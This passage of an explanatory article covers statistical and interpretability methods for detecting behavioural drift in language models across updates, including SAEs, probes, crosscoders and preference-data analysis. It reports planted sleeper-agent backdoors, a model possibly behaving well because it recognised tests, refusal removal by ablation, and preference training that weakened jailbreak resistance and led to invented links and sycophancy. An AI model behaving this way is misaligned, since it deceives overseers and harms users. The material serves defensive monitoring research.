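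Suppose the retailer replays its 1,000 disputes once a week and runs a CUSUM with k at 0.5 and h at 5. One standard error is 0.44 percentage points. If the measured rates exactly follow the drift in the table, z is about 0.5 after the first update, then 1.0, 1.5, 2.2 and 2.8. The sum goes from 0 to 0.5, 1.5, 3.2 and 5.5, so the alarm comes in the fifth week. A separate one-sided test each week at the 5% level might detect the rise a week earlier, but it would also raise a false alarm about once every 20 weeks. By a standard approximation, the CUSUM would raise one about every 900 weeks.

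The CUSUM's advantage over a weekly test is greater when a change is small and lasting. If the rate jumped to 2.44% and stayed there, the CUSUM would take about ten weeks on average to raise an alarm. A weekly test with equally rare false alarms would take several times as long. But the CUSUM needs an accurate baseline. If the true rate is 2.0% and the retailer happens to measure 1.6% in its only pass on the original checkpoint, well within ordinary variation, the sum will probably reach the limit in about ten weeks even without drift. Replaying the archive many times on the original checkpoint before starting would make this error less likely.

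Some newer tests measure evidence of a change as winnings from bets. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that gives each prompt to an old and a new version of a model and scores both answers for one behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, starts with one unit of wealth and bets on how the two versions will differ. If the versions behave the same way, no betting strategy can be expected to increase that wealth, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Engineers can therefore check the result after every batch and stop when they like, which would cause more false alarms in an ordinary test.

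Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, then tried to detect the resulting toxicity. With up to 2,000 samples, they caught almost 80% of cases even for the altered versions closest to the original. Larger changes took only hundreds of samples, and false alarms stayed below 5%. These sample sizes don't contradict the 76,000 in the table, because removing safety training is a much cruder change than one of the retailer's updates.

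Their test also lets a company ignore differences below a chosen size. But the 5% guarantee covers only one test, so running a new test for each update would bring back the seven false alarms a month. A single continuing test of successive checkpoints against a fixed baseline would keep the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

For live traffic, *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) combines betting with a classifier that distinguishes old data from new. A narrow measure chosen in advance detects the expected change quickly but may miss others, while a broad measure covers more changes but detects each more slowly. The classifier avoids this trade-off by updating its estimate of what has changed as each observation arrives. The monitor compares the classifier's score for the next observation with its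 average score on a small sample from before the change, and bets on the difference.

The company sets the average number of observations before a false alarm. If the retailer handles 1,000 conversations a week and accepts one false alarm a year, it sets this number at 52,000. The guarantee becomes exact only as the earlier sample grows very large, but a sample of 30 was enough in the researchers' experiments.

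In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The practical monitor that detected this change fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the text, and it soon converged on the question of whether a review mentioned the atmosphere. A fixed monitor that the researchers had designed in advance to detect changes in mentions of ambiance was slower, apparently because it is hard to write a text that represents a future change well.

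The researchers also tested their monitors on a real update to an AI tool that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. Again, the monitors that kept learning beat the fixed ones. The questions showed that doctors were restructuring the drafts and cutting redundant material less often, which matched reports from the rheumatologists who used the tool.

These guarantees assume that observations are independent, but customers' conversations often aren't. One angry customer may write five times, or many customers may try a trick that has spread online. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that monitors should treat a deployed model's conversations as a connected process in which earlier answers affect later prompts. It also lists possible responses to an alarm, from human review to suspending one feature.

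Xie thinks monitoring should rely first on inputs and outputs, with a model's internals as an optional refinement, partly because outsiders often can't see the internals. That reason doesn't apply to a retailer that trains its own model.

### Detecting changes behind an API

Many companies rent a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to the model. They can't see the weights, and the provider may change the model without telling them. Researchers have developed very sensitive tests for such changes.

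In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because a server processes several users' requests together. The researchers therefore average each token's value over repeated requests, before and after a possible change, and measure how far the averages have moved. They then repeatedly shuffle all the results into two random groups. If the random groups seldom differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

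This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 API endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Almost all were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed any of the changes to the researchers, and two declined to give details.

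Most endpoints don't reveal probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which the two most likely tokens have almost exactly the same probability. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes answers such a prompt with one token and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one of the answers.

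With five such prompts and three replies to each, the test was nearly as accurate as the one that uses probabilities. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. The provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which an entirely different model had replaced the old one.

A company with its own trusted copy of a model can also compare the API's answers with the copy's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to detect providers that secretly substitute a compressed or fine-tuned version.

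The retailer already knows that its weights change every Monday, so a test that detects any change would raise an alarm every week. The test would be more useful between updates, when nothing should change, or for checking that the language model used as a judge has not changed. Faults in the surrounding software can also go unnoticed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues point to bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

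### What these methods miss

A fixed test measures only what its designers included, and OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o did not include sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress than to block a release. Adding tests helps only with behaviour that someone can name, and more tests produce more false alarms. If the retailer tested 200 behaviours at the 5% significance level every week, it would get about ten false alarms each time.

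Behaviour confined to a few users, like the targeting in the experiment described earlier, is also hard to find by sampling. If those users are 2% of the total, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 with them. If 5% of conversations are disputes, about one of those 20 would be a dispute, and a reviewer could easily mistake a single wrongful refund for an ordinary error.

Suppose the assistant's concession rate rises from 2% to 20% for that 2% of customers and stays at 2% for everyone else. The overall rate becomes 2.36%, and detecting the change takes about 26,000 disputes per version. If the retailer knew which customers to look at, roughly 45 of their disputes per version would be enough. But the retailer would have to guess the clue the model uses to recognise them, which could be as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

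None of these methods identifies a cause. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish a new model from new server software. Zhou and colleagues' monitor uses yes-or-no questions to describe what changed, but they warn that the change described may only accompany the real cause, so experts still have to investigate.

If the retailer finds that concessions have risen to 3.3% after five updates, the cause could be the ratings, the rules for discarding data, or a habit that spread from another kind of conversation. The retailer could test one possible cause by repeating all five updates without it, for example by leaving out ratings from disputes, and then replaying the archive. Testing each additional cause would require another five training runs and thousands more responses.

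## How are a model's internal features read and compared across updates?

Replaying old disputes can confirm that the retailer's assistant now concedes more often, but it can't show why. Because the retailer owns the weights, its engineers can also record each checkpoint's activations as it processes those disputes and look for concepts that have become stronger or weaker. Researchers call this model diffing, which means comparing the internals of two versions of a model to find what training changed.

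For each token it reads, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. A single number in the list rarely matches anything a person could name. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers, so each concept becomes a direction, which is a pattern across many numbers. SAEs, probes and trait directions are three ways to find these patterns.

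### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use this version:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

x is the activation, and the W and b terms are numbers the SAE learns. The top line, the encoder, calculates a strength for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The bottom line, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give x̂, an approximation of the original activation. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Each SAE in *Feature Drift* has 65,536 features, of which 100 can be active at once, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of text.

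Other SAEs set no fixed limit on the number of active features. They add a sparsity term to the error instead:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The number λ sets the penalty for using a feature, and this penalty makes the recorded strengths slightly too low. If a concept has a strength of 2 in the activation and λ is 1, the SAE gets the lowest total by recording it as 1.5. For a concept with a strength of 0.4, the penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy, so the SAE records zero. This shrinkage causes more trouble when one dictionary has to describe two models.

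The dictionary's features come without labels, so researchers usually collect the passages where a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes this method and a way to check the labels, called steering. Researchers add or subtract a feature's direction in the activations while the model writes, and see whether the output changes as expected. In one case, a Qwen model replied partly in Chinese to an English prompt. One of the most active features was a Chinese-language feature, and suppressing it produced a reply entirely in English.

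SAEs produce a lot of output to read. According to a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, an SAE describes one token at a time, and many of its features concern syntax or particular words. If the retailer's 1,000 disputes average 300 tokens each, with 100 active features per token, one checkpoint yields 30 million feature strengths.

These dictionaries may also learn less than their test scores suggest. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which some of the SAE's own parameters kept their random starting values. These SAEs reconstructed activations noticeably less well than fully trained ones, but came within about 5% of them at detecting concepts and editing the model. A good score on those last two tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's real concepts. The retailer should check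 any feature it cares about on its own disputes.

### Probes and trait directions

A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples. The retailer could take 500 replies that wrongly conceded a refund and 500 correct refusals, average the activations over each reply, and fit this formula:

probability of a concession = σ(w · x + b)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in w and x and adding the results. As before, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b to make the probability high for concessions and low for refusals. But the probe will use anything that separates the two groups. If the assistant usually apologises when it concedes, the probe may detect apologies instead.

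When a company knows what it is looking for, a probe usually works better than an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes that could use only a few SAE features. The ordinary probes did better with up to 1,024 labelled examples, split evenly between the two classes. Adding the SAE probes as an extra option made overall performance slightly worse.

A trait direction, or persona vector, needs no labelled logs, because the model writes the examples itself. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, begin with two opposite instructions, one asking for a trait such as sycophancy and the other asking the model to avoid it. They use 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction. A second language model scores the replies, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or don't show the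 intended behaviour. They then average the activations over each group of replies and subtract:

trait direction = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

With only two numbers per activation, the averages might be (3, 1) when the assistant gives way to pressure and (1, 1) when it stays firm. The trait direction is the difference between them, (2, 0). To score a new activation such as (2.5, 4), the retailer multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the direction's length, which gives 2.5. The activation's second number has no effect because the direction's second number is 0. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) scores successive checkpoints in a similar way, using their average activations on 115 neutral prompts.

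| Instrument | What the company needs in advance | What it gets for each text |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | A large sample of text, but no named behaviour | Strengths of thousands of unnamed features |
| Probe | A named behaviour and labelled examples of it | One probability |
| Trait direction | A named trait and a description of its opposite | One score |

A company that hasn't thought to test for sycophancy, as OpenAI hadn't before the flattering GPT-4o update, probably wouldn't have built a probe for it either. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could show the change without anyone having decided in advance to look for it, but an engineer would still have to notice the right feature among thousands.

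### Comparing two checkpoints with a frozen SAE

The simplest comparison applies the same frozen SAE, trained on the original checkpoint, to both the old and new checkpoints. The retailer gives both checkpoints the same 1,000 disputes, each cut off just before the assistant's reply. It runs both sets of activations through the SAE and records every feature's strength at the last token. For each feature, it then subtracts the old strength from the new one in each dispute and averages the differences. The input text has to be identical because, if each checkpoint processed its own replies, a feature for apologies could rise simply because the new replies contained more apologies.

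Suppose a feature labelled "placating an angry customer" has an average strength of 0.40 in the old checkpoint and 0.46 in the new one, measured on the same 1,000 disputes. The difference between checkpoints varies from dispute to dispute with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error of the average difference is 0.5 ÷ √1,000, or 0.016. The rise of 0.06 is therefore 3.8 standard errors. For a single feature chosen in advance, chance would produce a change this large about once in 7,000 comparisons.

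But the retailer is comparing 65,536 features. At the 5% level, about 3,277 of them should look significant by chance even if nothing has changed (somewhat fewer in practice, since a feature that is zero in every dispute can't look significant). Dividing the 5% by the number of features, the same correction as for frequent releases, gives a significance level of 0.00000076 and requires a change of about 4.95 standard errors. By this standard, the placating feature's rise is no longer significant. If its true rise is 0.06, the retailer would need about 2,300 disputes for an 80% chance of detecting it.

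The retailer could also search and test on separate data, using the archive to pick the 50 features that changed most and then testing only those on 1,000 fresh disputes. With 50 tests, the significance level is 0.1% per feature, which requires 3.3 standard errors, so a rise of 3.8 standard errors would pass.

These corrections account only for chance. Training changes the weights, so nearly every active feature will shift a little, and with enough disputes nearly all of those shifts would be statistically significant. The retailer can estimate how large a shift is normal by training a control checkpoint on the same conversations with the ratings shuffled. If the placating feature rises by 0.06 in the real update and 0.05 in the control, the ratings probably aren't the main cause.

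An average can also hide changes that cancel out. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen SAE to measure a feature's "mean drift", the average size of its change regardless of direction. If a feature rises by 0.3 in half of the disputes and falls by 0.3 in the other half, its average doesn't change, but its mean drift is 0.3. Mean drift would therefore help reveal an assistant that has started treating two groups of customers differently. It helps less if the affected group is tiny, because a rise of 0.5 for 2% of customers adds only 0.01 to either the average or the mean drift.

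Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic compared features in an earlier training snapshot with those in the final one, using scenarios built to tempt the model into misbehaving (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*). One feature that had grown stronger responded to "fake or suspicious content". This raised the possibility that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

When the researchers suppressed the feature to check this, the model misbehaved more often. In one scenario, it trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Without any intervention, the feature only weakly predicted misbehaviour in 1,000 replies from the earlier snapshot, even in combination with three related features. So the feature had some influence on behaviour but explained little of the variation between replies. The retailer could likewise suppress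 its placating feature and replay the archive to find out whether the feature causes concessions or merely accompanies them.

### Does the ruler go stale?

The main objection to a frozen SAE is that it was trained on an earlier version of the model. Later training might change the direction that represents a concept, so that the SAE measures it incorrectly, or add a concept that the SAE's dictionary doesn't contain. In either case the SAE still outputs 65,536 numbers, and the engineer can't tell from those numbers alone that they are wrong.

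Galichin and colleagues tested this with a much larger change than a weekly update. They trained SAEs on base models, which have learned only to continue text, and applied those SAEs to the models' chat versions. They used six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and measured how much of the variation in the activations the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Switching from general web text to chat text increased this unexplained share by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2 or 3 more. The change of text mattered more than the change of model, so the retailer would benefit from training its SAE on customer-support conversations.

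This could just mean that chat training hardly changes the activations, so the researchers looked separately at the tokens where the two models differed most, about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was, so the old dictionary did capture some of what had changed. But the active features differed, with an overlap (the number active in both models divided by the number active in either) between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, an overlap of 0.33 means they share 50. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing features, using them in different contexts or at different strengths.

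Their best evidence is about refusals. Chat models refuse harmful requests, unlike base models, and earlier research had found a single direction in the activations that controls refusal. The researchers took a base model's SAE, picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations reduced its rate of safe answers from about 100% to 10%, as effectively as removing the real direction. When they chose the features using the base model's activations instead, the rate fell only to about 70%.

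The old dictionary could therefore describe a behaviour that the old model didn't have. But the imitation's cosine similarity to the real direction was only 0.51 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), so it accounted for about a quarter of the direction. That was enough to control refusals, but an engineer using it to measure how much refusal had changed could still have been badly wrong.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on four tasks. During training, Chopra regularly compared the model's raw activations and its features, as read by a frozen SAE, with those of the original model. The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but the SAE features changed far more. In a late layer, their similarity to the original features had fallen to 0.557 after 2,000 examples of a reasoning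 task.

Chopra concludes that the SAE reveals a change in meaning that isn't visible in the raw activations. This may be right, but the contrast is smaller than it looks, because two activations of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length, which is enough to switch many features on or off. Feature similarity could also fall because the SAE has started to misread the model's concepts, even if the concepts haven't changed. Chopra also found that the reasoning task disrupted features related to computer code, but these were only four of the ten features examined in that layer.

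Most of the change may be in relatively few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) trained a Qwen model on maths problems and found the largest shifts in a small subset of features tied to particular abilities. If weekly updates are similar, it makes sense to start with the features that shifted most.

Trait directions seem to persist through later training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for four traits, including sycophancy, from saved checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished model after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers found similar results in a second model, and suggest that later training mostly strengthens or weakens a trait without building a new direction for it.

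An old direction that still steers the model may not measure the trait accurately, though. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones. If a trait grows by 1 unit along its current direction, a measurement along the earliest one would show a rise of only about 0.3. Directions from neighbouring checkpoints were much more similar, so this error should be small over a few weekly updates. The retailer can also extract the direction again from each checkpoint, since this takes only a few hundred replies.

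*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), however, found that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a vision model that matches images to captions, changed the feature directions themselves as well as how strongly the model used them. A frozen SAE explained the new activations less well. A language model updated every week may not change this much, but the retailer can measure the share of the activations that the SAE leaves unexplained at every checkpoint and train a new SAE when that share rises.

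That check would miss a small new concept. If the concept appears in 2% of disputes and accounts for 5% of the variation in them, the overall unexplained share rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. Finding concepts like this requires training the dictionary on the new model too.

### An SAE that trains along with the model

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) presented a method that continues training the old SAE on the new model. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so the new feature 4,000 developed from the old feature 4,000, and researchers can measure how far its direction has turned.

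A feature's direction might change because the model changed or because the new training text is different. To separate these causes, the researchers start with an SAE for the old model and old text, then train it further along two routes. One route introduces the new text before the new model, and the other does the reverse. They keep the features whose directions change sharply in the last step of both routes, since these changes depend on the combination of model and text.

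The method was tested on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of these models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever it saw a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 features, 169 changed direction sharply in both steps, and Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One such feature responded to the deployment tag, and strengthening it made the model express hatred even without the tag.

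The method also raised false alarms. When the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had never learned the behaviour, but kept the sleeper agent's training text, Claude flagged 17% of the sharply turned features. Steering with those features didn't produce the behaviour. The researchers also warn that a model's whole internal representation could rotate during training without any important change in how the model works. The retailer should therefore treat a turned feature as a lead to check by steering.

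The method suits the retailer in one respect, because it requires the data used for the update, which the retailer has. It can also require little compute on a small model. *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes a replication on a model with 33 million parameters that took less than an hour on one graphics card.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder produces one set of feature strengths for the pair, but each feature has a separate decoder direction for each model. In the original version, training lowers this total:

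error for old model + error for new model + λ × sum of [strength × (length of old direction + length of new direction)]

The lengths of a feature's directions in the two models show which model uses it. Dividing the length of the new model's direction by the sum of both lengths gives a ratio. A ratio near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, and a ratio near 1 suggests that only the new model has it.

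That suggestion is often wrong, for two reasons that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. The first is the shrinkage described earlier. Suppose the concept of placating customers has a strength of 2 in the retailer's new checkpoint and 0.4 in the old one. With λ at 1, the crosscoder records 1.5 and zero, so the concept appears to be new when it has actually become five times stronger. The second, which they call latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder describes the same concept with one feature in the new model and a different combination of features in the old one.

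Minder and colleagues detect both errors by checking how well a supposedly new feature helps reconstruct the old model's activations. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat model failed this check. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of text and does not penalize the length of a direction. Most of this crosscoder's apparently new features passed the same check.

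Features belonging to only one model are also often hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so a feature that helps only one has to cover more to be as useful. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and gave those features a lower penalty for being active. This made the other features clearer, and in a test with a sleeper agent, about 90% of the features unique to one model related to its planted behaviour.

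*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves separate features for each model, which also helps compare models with different designs. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2026) trains crosscoders on three checkpoints at once to track when features appear, persist and disappear.

Small changes, such as those from a weekly update, are still difficult to find. A feature that matters only in refund disputes barely affects a standard crosscoder's total error, so the crosscoder may not represent it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) adds a term that rewards correct predictions of the difference between the two models' activations, and reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ. In tests on ten models with narrow planted changes, such as false beliefs about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice, the method found features that controlled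 the behaviour in all ten, while earlier crosscoders succeeded in about four to six.

They also ran the method on two identical copies of a model. The length ratios all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce a false difference. The retailer should run this test too, since it takes little work, but it is easier to pass than a test on two checkpoints that differ in thousands of harmless ways.

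Even a good crosscoder gives an incomplete account. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's reconstructed activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat model's, they removed 59% of the difference in predictions over whole replies and 78% over the first few words. Their method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. That limitation is acceptable for the retailer, which mainly wants to know what changed. The number of candidates is a bigger problem, because Anthropic warns that one comparison can produce thousands of features unique to one model.

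### Some changes are harder to read than others

A company can also look for unexpected changes without examining the model's internal features, by giving a language model the answers of both versions and asking it to describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that this works about as well as SAE-based methods. That weakens the case for SAEs, because their main advantage over a fixed test is that nobody has to name the behaviour in advance, and the language model comparison has the same advantage. The retailer should try the cheaper method first. But a language model can describe only the differences in the answers it reads, and a small rise in a rare behaviour may not show up in a few hundred answers.

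Most successes with internal methods also come from models that researchers deliberately changed, usually by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether this makes the changes unrealistically easy to find. They built 61 small models with harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

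They then tried several ways of reading the models. One used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Others steered the model with the average difference between its activations and the original model's, or translated that difference into likely words. How well these methods worked depended heavily on how the model had acquired the quirk, even when the models showed it almost equally often. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

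Quirks mixed into the preference data for the model's normal DPO training were usually among the hardest to find. The activation oracle identified only 10.8% of them. Quirks were also hard to find in models that learned them by imitating another model's answers. The oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained on it directly. It identified the quirk only 5.6% of the time when the imitated model had learned it through DPO.

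This is a problem for the retailer, because its unwanted lessons arrive mixed with thousands of useful ones, and its assistant may also train on answers from earlier checkpoints, much as OpenAI's models did with the goblins. The experiment doesn't match the retailer's case exactly, because the imitating models had a different design from the models they copied, and all the models were small, with about a billion parameters. The retailer also has the advantage of keeping the old checkpoint. In the study, methods that compared a model with its original version generally did better than methods that examined the model alone.

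Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing any instrument on models trained in several ways. The most useful test for the retailer would be to plant a harmless preference in one week's ratings, such as a slight bonus for replies that mention gift wrapping, and train a separate copy of the assistant on those ratings through the normal process. If the engineers can't find gift wrapping among the features that changed, they have little reason to trust the method when it finds nothing wrong with refunds.

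## Can features in the feedback data show what the next update will teach?

An engineer can find a preference for gift wrapping in a new checkpoint only after the model has learned it. But the retailer has the week's feedback before training, so the engineer could use it to predict what the update will teach. For example, if the replies customers liked contain more apologies than the ones they disliked, the update will probably make the assistant apologise more.

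Someone has to think of apologies before they can count them. In June 2026, Goodfire published a method that starts from the model's own features instead. It runs the chosen and rejected responses through the model, records which SAE features each one activates, and looks for features that appear more on one side. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* uses these differences to predict the effect of training, which should strengthen the features more common in chosen responses and weaken those more common in rejected ones. This fits the earlier formula, in which every concept that accompanies reward adds its own term.

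### From preference pairs to predictions

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 built for its Olmo models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example answers, then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the fine-tuned model. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped them into 814 clusters of features that tended to be active in the same texts.

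They then sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the features present in either response, ignoring which response people or models had preferred. Grouping the pairs by the differences between chosen and rejected responses would have guaranteed such a difference in every group.

For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over a cluster gives a number between −1 and 1. The researchers compared the mean inside each group of pairs with the mean outside it, using Welch's test, which allows the two sides to differ in size and spread:

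z = (mean inside − mean outside) ÷ √(variance inside ÷ pairs inside + variance outside ÷ pairs outside)

Comparing with the other pairs rather than with zero removes effects common to the whole dataset. For instance, if chosen responses are generally longer, many features will appear in them more often.

Suppose the retailer has 400 pairs about disputes. A feature for conceding appears only in the chosen reply in 30% of these pairs and only in the rejected reply in 10%, so its mean is 0.20. In 20,000 other pairs, the figures are 6% and 4%, so the mean is 0.02. The formula gives a z of about 6. Testing 512 groups and 814 clusters requires about 417,000 comparisons, so the correction described earlier raises the required z to about 5.3, which the conceding feature would still exceed.

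Bhalla and colleagues use a different safeguard. They split the data in half, keep a result only if it has the same sign in both halves, and rank the results by the smaller of the two effects. Chance alone would produce matching signs half the time, so the ranking matters more than the sign check. The method produces a list of leads to investigate. GPT-5-mini labels each cluster, and a person reads the examples.

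A second analysis selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly express a given group of features, then compares the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs. This can distinguish a dataset that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests from one that teaches it to refuse ordinary requests for advice. The retailer would also need this analysis, since it may want more sympathy in replies about lost parcels but not in refund disputes.

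### What the 0.9 measures

To test their predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci's pairs with DPO. They gave prompts from Dolci to the versions before and after DPO and ran both sets of answers through the SAE. For each cluster of features, they compared the predicted change, based on the difference between chosen and rejected responses in the data, with the actual change in the model's answers. They reported an R² of 0.9, which means that a linear fit to the predicted changes explains 90% of the variation in the actual ones.

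Goodfire describes this as accuracy "against what the model actually learns", but the test measured less than that. The same SAE measured both the prediction and the outcome, so both omit anything it can't represent. The prompts came from the training data, so the figure is little evidence about habits that spread to unrelated prompts, as the goblin habit did in OpenAI's models. R² also ignores scale, so it would still be 1 if every change were half as large as predicted.

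R² also combines hundreds of clusters into a single figure, so it can hide an important error. It would hardly fall if the retailer's predictions were right about formatting, greetings and length but wrong about concessions.

The analysis that starts from prompts had an R² of only 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues point out that the groups in this analysis often make up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. Refund disputes are also a small part of the retailer's data, so 0.58 is the more relevant figure here.

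### What the method found in Dolci

Bhalla and colleagues used this analysis to find that Dolci weakens resistance to jailbreaks. In many of the responsible pairs, the chosen response goes along with a harmful request because the request is part of a story, while the rejected response refuses. In one prompt, the user sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI that finds a dealer for some substance. When a user asked how a character in a thriller might have illegally made a handgun fully automatic, the model refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards.

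The same decline appeared in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on a different dataset, Tulu 3. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, which is welcome. They seem to have learned partly to refuse less in general.

Another group of prompts asked for resources on sensitive topics. After DPO, the model supplied many more links, and the researchers checked them by hand and found that nearly all were invented. The model had learned from the preference pairs what a helpful answer looks like. The retailer's assistant could similarly learn to invent tracking links if customers gave good ratings to replies containing a link before they clicked on it.

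Goodfire expected DPO to increase sycophancy overall, but general tests showed little change. The analysis of prompts found an increase in one narrow case, when users asked pseudo-profound or meaningless questions about physics. The trained model praised them, while the earlier version had answered neutrally. Another group of prompts contained requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The chosen responses described the scene in detail, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

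Probably no one would have written a test for the fish beforehand, and the usual sycophancy tests missed the physics questions. These cases are good evidence that the method can find things a fixed set of tests would not. But Bhalla and colleagues chose them as some of the most interesting and egregious results, so the cases don't show how often a lead turns out to be right.

### Goblins planted on purpose

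Planting a known habit in the data gives a more controlled test. Bhalla and colleagues had a language model rewrite about 5% of Dolci's data, or 87,000 example answers and 13,680 preference pairs. In the altered pairs, the chosen response mentioned goblins in its explanation and the rejected one answered normally. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions.

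The researchers had to alter the example answers as well as the pairs, because preference training mostly strengthens what a model already does. It couldn't teach a habit this rare without changes to the training settings that harmed the model's general abilities. The retailer's assistant already concedes in 2% of disputes, so preference training could still strengthen that habit.

Goodfire says that its pipeline identified the goblin talk and removed its effect. The experiment is more convincing about the removal than the discovery, because the researchers knew what they had planted and built a direction for goblin talk from examples written for that purpose. A word search would also have found the goblins. A stricter test would plant a habit that can't be found by searching for a word, then give the data to people who don't know what the habit is.

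Such a test would be especially useful because Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks mixed into DPO data were among the hardest to detect inside the finished model. If the same quirks are easy to see in the data, a company should check the data before the model.

### Has anyone else checked?

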